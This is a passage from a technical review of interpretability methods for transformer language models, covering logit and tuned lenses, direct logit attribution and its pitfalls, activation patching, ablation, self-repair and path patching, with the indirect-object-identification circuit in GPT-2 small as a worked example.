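| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The gap between the two lenses is largest in the middle of the model and disappears at the end, where both give the model's actual output. At a cutoff of 16 percent, the answer is first readable at layer 5 with the tuned lens and at layer 7 with the logit lens. But both readings improve fastest in layers 7 to 9. The layers where a reading improves fastest therefore seem a safer finding than the layer where it first passes a cutoff.

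Balogh's counts also show that correct readings can disappear. The tuned lens ranked the right token first at some depth for 47 percent of tokens, but the model's final output was right for only 39 percent. For the remaining 8 percent of tokens, either later layers overwrote a correct prediction or the lens was right by luck. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where later layers rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

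The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens, but the logit lens can be the better guide to where something happens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer of Gemma-2-2B for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to push the model toward an answer. A search over all 26 layers had already found the best layer for each of five kinds of task. The logit lens gave that layer, or one nearly as good, for four of the five, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens gave a layer that was three layers too early, where steering had 8 percent of the effect it had at the best layer.

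The paper's explanation is that a steering vector reaches the output through the model's own normalization and output matrix, without any learned correction, and the logit lens measures that route. The same reasoning applies to a head that writes an answer. The tuned lens learns which final answers tend to follow from a given residual stream, so it may predict "Mary" from partial clues before any head has written "Mary" in a form the output matrix can use. According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. For locating the head that writes the answer, the logit lens is probably the better starting point where it works. When it shows no answer at an earlier layer, the tuned lens can be used to check whether the information is missing or only in another format.

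Barez and colleagues also describe the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It measures how a small change to the stream at one layer changes the final stream at that position and later ones, then averages this effect over many prompts. The average replaces the tuned lens's learned map. The lens is meant to show what a layer's content makes the model more likely to output, including at later positions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers, which limits its use for early heads.

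### What attribution leaves out

With $\sigma$ frozen, the attributions add up exactly to the logit difference. But a component's attribution is not exactly how much the logit difference would change if the component were removed, because removal also changes $\sigma$, which rescales everything else in the stream.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. To measure each head's true direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final stream of GPT-2 small, recomputed the normalization and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. This effect excludes any reaction by later components, such as compensating for the missing head (self-repair). The attributions were off by 49 percent of the average size of the true effects (95 percent interval, 30 to 66 percent). Baroni and colleagues then replaced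 $\sigma$ with a constant throughout the model, one normalization step at a time, and retrained briefly after each replacement. The error was zero in the resulting model, which confirms that the normalization caused it.

The 49 percent error is probably less serious for circuit work than it sounds, because the error grows with the total that gets rescaled, and logit differences are usually much smaller than logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributed 0.1 of it, and removing the head shrinks $\sigma$ by 1 percent. The remaining 14.9 grows to 15.05, so the head's true effect is −0.05 and the attribution has the wrong sign. If the same head contributed 0.1 to a logit difference of 3.0, the remaining 2.9 would grow to only 2.93, and the true effect would be 0.07. Baroni and colleagues tested only single logits, so the error for logit differences remains to be measured.

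Contributions can also cancel on a large scale. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split predictions into the contributions of single MLP neurons and single output channels of heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net result. The apparent size of a circuit therefore depends on whether contributions are compared with the net result or with the absolute total, which ignores their sign. In the Mary example, head A supplies 80 percent of the net 3.0, but only half of the 4.8 units that all components wrote in either direction. In Oskin's main model, 53 components carry 90 percent of a prediction when measured against the net, but it takes thousands to reach that share of the absolute total.

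Oskin also kept just eight components at the final position, set all others there to zero, and still got the same token. Components at earlier positions still ran, however, and a circuit may depend on them. In the "Vernon Dursley" example, the previous-token head writes its output at the position of "Dursley". The sum for the final prediction covers only what components wrote at the last position, so it has no separate term for that output. It attributes the copying of "Dursley" entirely to the induction head, even though that head needs the previous-token head's output to find the word.

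Even at the same position, the output matrix may be the wrong way to read what one component passes to another. Oskin tried to predict which components feed a given component in the middle of the model. Scoring the sending component's output through the output matrix and the receiving component's input in the terms of the receiving layer gave a correlation of −0.02, no better than chance. Scoring both in the terms of the receiving layer gave 0.28. A head with almost no direct attribution may therefore still supply something that a later head uses.

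### When later heads erase an earlier one

Attribution can also give a head credit for an effect that never reaches the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in GELU-4L, a model with four layers of eight heads. They followed the output of one head in layer 0, called L0H2, through the later layers. If $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the stream at some later point, the share of $b$ still present in $a$ is

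$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio was about 1 right after L0H2 wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 percent of what L0H2 had written.

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads write in that direction because they read L0H2's output. They subtracted that output from what the heads read through their value matrices, while leaving it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after layer 2, so most of the removal depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output and writing a negative copy of it. The heads probably do this because the stream in GELU-4L has 512 dimensions, and removing information that later layers no longer need makes room for other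 information.

Direct logit attribution multiplies L0H2's output by the output matrix as if that output had reached the last layer unchanged. The sum over all heads is still correct because the six later heads receive matching negative terms. But anyone who reads only the largest positive terms will credit L0H2 with an effect that the later heads have mostly removed. Over 30 samples of training text, the six heads' terms canceled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution to the difference between the model's top two tokens.

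To show the problem, Janiak and colleagues picked four tokens that L0H2's output happens to favor, including "bottom" and "Church", and wrote a prompt for each that the model completes with that token. One prompt described something in a cupboard, either on the top or on the "bottom", and attribution credited L0H2 with favoring "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with the input from unrelated text, 300 times, while comparing the same tokens. L0H2's attribution barely changed, although it should have collapsed if the head had used the cupboard sentence to work out the answer. The same replacement severely changed the attributions of the four other heads with the highest attribution on each prompt.

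L0H2 therefore pushes in much the same direction whatever the text, and later heads remove most of that push. The remainder could slightly favor some tokens in every text, but it cannot explain why the model chose "bottom" in that sentence.

Janiak and colleagues recommend two remedies. The first is to average attributions over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference cancels out. In the IOI task, for example, if "Mary" and "John" swap roles in half the prompts, a head that always favors "Mary" helps on one half and hurts equally on the other. The second is to combine attribution with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run and recomputes the later layers. The study covers one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common such erasure is. But the input check takes little compute and would be worth running on any early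 head with a large attribution.

### The logit lens across checkpoints

Most logit lens tools show a single trained model, but *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) has a slider for moving through a model's checkpoints. It runs in a web browser. For Pythia-70M, which has six layers, it covers 38 checkpoints from the untrained model to step 143,000.

One of the prompts was "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000. It then lost first place for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and its probability fell to a low of 3.0 percent at step 32,000. By the end of training it was the top prediction again, with a probability of only 8.2 percent. "Tokyo" ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

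These figures come from the lens after the last layer, which is the model's output, so they describe the model's behavior but don't show whether the mechanism behind it came and went. "Tokyo" competed with common words such as "the", whose probability peaked in the middle of training and then declined. A mechanism for recalling "Tokyo" could have persisted while "the" temporarily overtook "Tokyo". This could also explain the drop in Tokyo's own probability at step 32,000, because probabilities must add up to 1 and a gain for "the" lowers the rest. The logit of "Tokyo" minus the logit of another city would be more informative.

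The answer became readable one layer earlier as training went on, a change that the output alone cannot show. At step 8,000, "Tokyo" was the top prediction only after the sixth layer, and the top prediction after the fifth was "Japan". At step 143,000, "Tokyo" was the top prediction after both the fifth and sixth layers, while the fourth gave "capital". This is one prompt in a very small model. The computation may have moved to an earlier layer, or the output matrix may only have become better at decoding the fifth layer.

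The timing differed for other prompts. Pythia-70M first completed a line of code correctly at step 1,000 and an idiom at step 2,000, but did not rank "Washington" first until step 32,000. Okada and colleagues see a progression from syntax to meaning to facts, though with 16 curated prompts this is more of a hypothesis than a result. The timing also did not steadily rise or fall with model size. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 72,000 in the 14-million-parameter model, 8,000 in the 70-million one and 32,000 in the 160-million one.

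### Comparing readings between checkpoints

The scale of logits changes during training, so a logit of 1 means different things at different checkpoints. An untrained model gives all tokens nearly equal logits, and training spreads them apart. At step 16, the top prediction of Pythia-70M typically had a probability of about 0.03 percent. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to a logit difference of 0.5 at an early checkpoint, and 0.9 to a difference of 3.0 at a later one. Its contribution has tripled, but its share has fallen from 60 to 30 percent. The head may not have changed, because tripling the gain in the final normalization would also triple every attribution in the model.

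Shares become huge when the total is close to zero, and they change sign when the model prefers the wrong answer, as Pythia 160M did for a time on IOI. Plotting the raw contribution next to the total avoids both problems. Showing how widely the logits spread at each checkpoint also helps.

A head's attribution depends on the vector it writes and on the direction in the output matrix that separates the two answer tokens, and both change during training. LensLapse therefore uses each checkpoint's own final normalization and output matrix. This gives the correct reading for each checkpoint, but a rising curve could still come from a change in either the vector or the direction. For two checkpoints close together, one could pass the earlier head's output through the later output matrix and see how much of the rise remains. This test means little for distant checkpoints, because the same direction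 in the residual stream may carry different information in each.

The tuned lens adds a third thing that changes between checkpoints, because its learned maps are fitted to one set of weights. Belrose and colleagues could fit all the maps for a model in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors, so refitting at every checkpoint is practical for small models. They also found that maps fitted to LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. But fine-tuning changes a model far less than early pre-training does, so this result doesn't justify reusing one lens from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Refitting also makes the results harder to interpret, because each new lens is trained to match a different final output. At step 512, the lens mostly learns to predict common words. If "Tokyo" then appears at layer 4 in a later checkpoint, the layer may have changed, or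 the new lens, trained to match a better output, may be decoding information that was already there. LensLapse does not yet support tuned lenses.

Software errors can also look like a training trend. Okada and colleagues found that storing Pythia-70M's weights in 8-bit form, a common way to save memory, did more damage at later checkpoints. The 8-bit model's top prediction after the last layer matched the full-precision model's in 88 percent of cases at step 8,000, but only 52 percent at step 143,000. They also warn that the widely used Transformers library returns the last layer's stream after normalization. A lens that normalizes it again can shift a logit by up to 0.59, enough to change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 1.8.

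Belrose and colleagues avoided most of these problems in an experiment on Pythia 12B. They fitted a tuned lens only to the final checkpoint and used it to find the layer after which the top answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing. They used only the model's answers from 143 earlier checkpoints to find the training step after which the answer to each question stayed fixed. On all 11 tasks they reported, questions that the model settled later in training also tended to be settled in later layers, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of the tasks and a negative one on two. The choice of lens reversed the finding on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. These correlations are across questions, however, and do not show that heads in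 later layers form later.

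## Which layers does the answer causally depend on?

The logit lens and direct logit attribution analyze a model without changing its activations. They can find the answer at some layer even if later layers never use it from there. To test whether later layers use it, researchers change an activation and check whether the answer changes. The main technique is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different run and recomputes everything after it.

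### One patching experiment, step by step

Patching needs two prompts that differ in the property under study. For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, paired normal prompts with versions that swap the name at S2, the second mention of the subject. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt then ends in "Mary gave a drink to", and its right answer is "John". The experiment takes three runs:

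1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen site with the saved clean value. Let the later layers recompute, and record the output.

The score in all three runs is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the patch moves the score toward its clean value, the site carries information that separates the two prompts. Researchers repeat the third run for every site they want to test.

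Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian version finds those that track the language. Deleting a head is less specific, because it worsens the answer if the head does anything the prompt requires.

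The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads the method finds. When Zhang and Nanda swapped S2, they detected only one of GPT-2 small's three Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name to the last position. When they changed the names at IO and S1 instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

### Restoring the answer and breaking it

The three runs above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the site is necessary to keep it.

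Their toy example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Breaking either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its saved value was computed with the head working and both words present. Denoising would therefore miss the head, even though the circuit needs it.

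Redundant heads cause the opposite problem:

| How heads A and B support the answer | Restore one of them | Break one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

What counts as sufficient also depends on the corrupted prompt. In the IOI example, the corrupted run still has the rest of the sentence, both names, and a working output matrix, so a patch that restores "Mary" supplies only what the swap at S2 removed.

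### The map of layers and positions

A common first experiment patches the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. The results form a heatmap with layers on one axis and prompt tokens on the other.

When the two prompts differ only at S2, the architecture alone determines much of this map. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the stream before S2 is the same in both runs and patching there has no effect. Restoring the embedding at S2 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, which fully restores the answer. Restoring the embedding at END changes nothing, because the token there is "to" in both prompts. After the last layer, restoring the stream at END restores the answer, while restoring it at S2 has no effect because no later layer can move that information to END.

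The experiment also shows the depth at which the effect moves from S2 to END. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small, early heads at S2 detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then carry this information to END, where it makes the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. If the circuit is right, the effect should fade at S2 and grow at END around those two layers.

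Dahiya and Blondin ran a noising version on the fully trained Pythia 160M, replacing the stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5 with the stream from a prompt that had a different name there. The mean logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.33, so the answer still depended on S2 at that depth. Random vectors of the same length lowered it to −0.34, so almost all of the drop came from losing the original content of S2 rather than from the substitute name.

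A strong effect in one cell shows that information needed for the answer passes through that point. An earlier layer may have computed it, because the residual stream also holds everything earlier layers wrote. Patching several layers together blurs the location further. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighboring MLPs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend trying single layers first.

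### Patching a head's output or only its attention

Researchers patch smaller pieces of a layer to find which component matters. Patching a head's output replaces everything the head writes. Patching its attention pattern replaces only the weights that determine which positions it reads from, and keeps the current run's value vectors, which hold what the head can copy from each position.

In a Name Mover, for example, swapping S2 leaves the value vectors at IO and S1 identical in both runs, because those names come before the change. Nearly all of the difference in the head's output must therefore come from where it attends. Restoring its attention pattern should restore most of its output, while restoring its values at the two names would do nothing. If the corrupted prompt had new names at IO and S1, the values would matter too. A researcher who uses only one kind of corruption could easily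 attribute to the head a result that depends on the choice of prompts.

When Zhang and Nanda restored only the value vectors of the S-Inhibition heads, the Name Movers' attention returned almost to normal, and the model recovered its full preference for the right name. So the information that redirects the Name Movers passes through those values.

### The recovery score and how it fails

Researchers usually report a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

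$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 after the patch, then $R = (2.0+1.0)/(3.0+1.0) = 0.75$. A patch with no effect scores 0 and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1, but the score can fall outside this range.

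The formula becomes unreliable at early checkpoints, when the gap between clean and corrupted scores is small. A model that has barely begun learning the task might score 0.05 on clean prompts and −0.05 on corrupted ones, a gap of 0.1. If chance variation among the prompts shifts the patched score by 0.2, the formula gives 200 percent recovery for a head that may do nothing. A plot of recovery over training can therefore show its largest values before the circuit exists.

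Studies of finished models have handled the same problem in several ways. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small gaps, leaving 229 of 256 on one task. Over training, this filter would keep different pairs at each checkpoint, so the curve would partly reflect a changing set of prompts. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) counts how often the patched model ranks the right option above the wrong one. This measure stays bounded, but it misses any effect too small to change the ranking.

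Averaging the logit differences over all prompts before dividing is more stable than averaging the ratios, because one pair with a tiny gap can't dominate the result. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages the ratios, but its gaps average 10 to 13 logits, so this choice is unlikely to distort its results much.

The simplest remedy is to plot the raw logit differences. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does this for a control in which the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal. The patched score stays flat, as expected. Dahiya and Blondin also report raw changes, which makes it easy to see that the effect of their S2 patch has the opposite sign early in training.

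### Logit difference or probability

Both guides to patching recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. Components add to the residual stream, so a head tends to contribute a fairly stable number of logits, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

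Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on IOI. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so probability missed it, though logit difference detected it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and the measure missed both heads.

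Models early in training have this problem even on clean prompts, because they may give both names very low probabilities, as Pythia 160M did at its worst point on IOI.

The logit difference can also mislead, because general damage can look like recovery. Suppose again that the clean score is 3.0 and the corrupted score is −1.0. If a patch damages the model until it has no preference between the names, the score rises to 0 and the formula gives 25 percent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's logit separately, which also helps with attribution.

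### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation is a form of patching without a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled. For most purposes, they recommend patching with a matched prompt over zero or mean ablation.

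Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. Their models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner. If a component's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component alone, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, which removes the difference between the two. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, four times as far from the midpoint as the false version. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the neuron's usual signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but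 not for every pair, and the dose from resampling depends on which prompt supplies the value.

This matters when comparing checkpoints. If further training moved the neuron's activations from 5 and 3 to 9 and 7, the neuron would separate the statements just as well, but zero ablation would shift its average activation by −8 instead of −4. The measured effect could grow even if the neuron's role hadn't changed. Mean ablation largely avoids this if researchers recompute the mean at each checkpoint.

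Removing a head also changes the final normalization, as described earlier for direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* for a last-layer head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. Resample ablation lowered the normalization's divisor, which enlarges the remaining logits, on 91 percent of those tokens. Mean ablation lowered it on 99 percent and zero ablation on 100 percent. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

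Some researchers instead corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. When Zhang and Nanda tested which layers of GPT-2 XL recall facts, noise produced peaks 2 to 5 times higher than swapped words did. On IOI, the Name Movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. Restoring the S-Inhibition values then recovered only 49 percent of the logit difference. The noise was supposed to remove one fact but apparently disrupted more of the circuit, so swapping words seems safer where a suitable swap exists.

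### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head, later components often make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measure this self-repair by comparing two changes that follow an ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount it contributes directly to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

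In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They removed whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a layer in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Another attention layer downstream often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top answer, pushed it down less. The model had trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and that had earlier been suggested as the cause of self-repair.

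Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text in several model families. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, and the prediction improved. On the tokens where a head contributed most, the change in normalization alone made up for roughly 30 percent of its direct effect. They describe this figure as a rough indication, calculated with each token's share limited to between 0 and 100 percent.

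They also say that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call the evidence anecdotal. If that holds up, ablation is more trustworthy for the induction circuit than for IOI.

IOI is probably the clearest case of the problem. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, but the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

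If a backup head contributes nothing while the Name Movers are intact, ablating it alone makes it look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, with the Name Movers present and with them removed, and ranked heads by the increase. This ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

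Much of self-repair may occur without a "backup" head switching on when another fails. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron always subtracts 70 percent of what that head wrote, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this account by gradually weakening a component. A backup with a switch should not respond until the weakening reaches some threshold, and then its output should jump, whereas a standing counterweight should change in proportion from the start. Of 81 downstream neurons and similar units, 68 had a reliable slope, and straight lines fitted at three levels of weakening predicted the response at other levels fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven opposed the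 signal. The other three did not follow a line, so I hesitate to say that counterweights explain all self-repair. A head can be a counterweight and still look dormant. For example, if it adds 0.5 of its own and subtracts 0.5 in response to the Name Movers, its net effect in the intact model is zero.

### How self-repair can distort a curve over training

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly at every checkpoint from step 2,000 onward. At step 2,000 no later components compensate for its removal, so ablating it causes a drop of 0.5. By step 50,000 later components compensate for 0.4, so ablating it causes a drop of only 0.1. The head's direct contribution hasn't changed, but the ablation curve has fallen by four fifths, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the circuit had dissolved or moved to other heads. If the head's contribution and the compensation grew by the same amount, the curve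 would stay flat while the head became much stronger.

There is some evidence that self-repair changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one Name Mover in GPT-2 small while fine-tuning the model on IOI. Self-repair of that head grew roughly linearly, then shifted abruptly. The results are described as initial and cover fine-tuning on only one task, so the size of the effect during pre-training remains open. Plotting a head's direct effect next to its ablation effect at each checkpoint would show any growing gap between them.

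### What patching one site at a time can miss

Circuit descriptions often use an effect measured on one head to predict what happens when something else changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why single-site patching cannot generally support such predictions.

In a simple example, the output of head B is always twice the output of head A. In the clean run, A's output is $a = 1$ and B's is $b = 2$. One hypothesis is that the heads' effects on the logit difference add up to $a + b$. Another is that their combined effect is $a + b + 0.5(a-1)(b-2a)$.

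| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Single-site patching covers only the first three rows, where the hypotheses agree because the extra term is zero whenever A is clean or B is recomputed from A. The last two rows show that raising B from 2 to 5 adds 3 under the first hypothesis regardless of A's value, but adds 6 under the second when A has changed.

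Heads in a trained model don't follow such exact lines, so the blindness is only partial. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of them, the kind of interaction in this example was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. That figure measures how well each experiment could detect an interaction, not whether the models contain one.

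To look for a real interaction, they combined four readouts, written $Y(\text{A}, \text{B})$ for the logit difference with each head's output either clean or patched:

$$T = Y(\text{patched}, \text{patched}) - Y(\text{patched}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{patched}) + Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean})$$

If B's effect stays the same after A changes, $T$ is zero. In the table, the first hypothesis gives $8 - 5 - 6 + 3 = 0$ and the second gives $7 - 1 - 6 + 3 = 3$.

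When the test was applied to pairs of S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in GPT-2 small, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. This is an average over the tested states within a run, and the largest deviation in a run was typically 17 percent. In a repeat on 24 new prompts, all eight sentence templates met the size limits set in advance. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those effects were too close to numerical noise.

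For these pairs, the effects of removing each head separately are a good guide to the effect of removing both. This does not hold for the Name Movers and their backups, where joint removal did nearly twice the damage of the separate removals. The result also does not cover earlier checkpoints, but the test would be easy to repeat there because it needs only two more readouts per tested state.

The test also fixes the Name Mover's output by hand. This excludes the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to act on the Name Mover, which is by changing where it attends. Studying that effect requires path patching, which sends a change from one head into a chosen later head and nowhere else.

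## How are heads in different layers shown to work together?

Path patching measures a head's effect along one route at a time. In ordinary patching, the change spreads to every later component that reads from the head, and the final score mixes these routes together. For example, replacing the output of an S-Inhibition head in GPT-2 small affects all three Name Movers, several other late heads and the logits.

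### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues developed path patching for IOI. They paired each prompt with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The researcher picks a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is a later head or the final residual stream. Then:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
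2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, so the change cannot travel through any of them.
3. Record what the receiver would compute from this altered input.
4. Run the original prompt a last time and change only the receiver, using the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and read the logit difference.

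If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection from sender to receiver matters for the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs. MLPs recompute their outputs in step 2, so a connection that looks direct may run through an MLP.

Step 3 can record a receiving head's three inputs (its query, keys and values) separately, so path patching can test each of the three kinds of composition in the running model instead of reading them from the weights.

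### Tracing IOI back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. With the final residual stream as the receiver, three heads stood out, known as the Name Movers: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9 and both counts start at zero. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed names through the part of each head that writes its output. The name passed in was among the top five output tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

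The next step was to trace what affects the Name Movers' queries, because their values seemed to just copy and their keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to contain much about which name will repeat. Four S-Inhibition heads affected the queries. Path patching all four at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

Repeating the procedure on each new group gave the rest of the circuit:

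| Heads | Layer and head | Works at | Attends to | Feeds into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | queries of the Name Movers |
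| Name Movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | logits |

Three weaker heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-Inhibition heads' keys. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's score, and eight backup heads bring the total to 26.

The induction heads' usual copying would not help in this circuit, because the token after the first "John" in "When Mary and John went" is "went". Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads instead pass on the position of the first "John". The S-Inhibition heads could then steer the Name Movers away from that position, the name "John", or both.

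To separate the two signals, they replaced the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal, and using unrelated names removes the information about "John".

| Name signal | Position signal kept | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences. Reversing the position is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name only halves its preference for the right one. With each signal coded as +1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal as 0 when random, a simple sum fits the table with an average error of 7 percent of the normal score:

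$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their outputs caused at least 88 percent of the drop that came from altering it in the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8 percent of that drop. An induction score would correctly identify heads 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads, but it would not show that they signal the repeated name's position in the IOI task.

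If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the mistakes.

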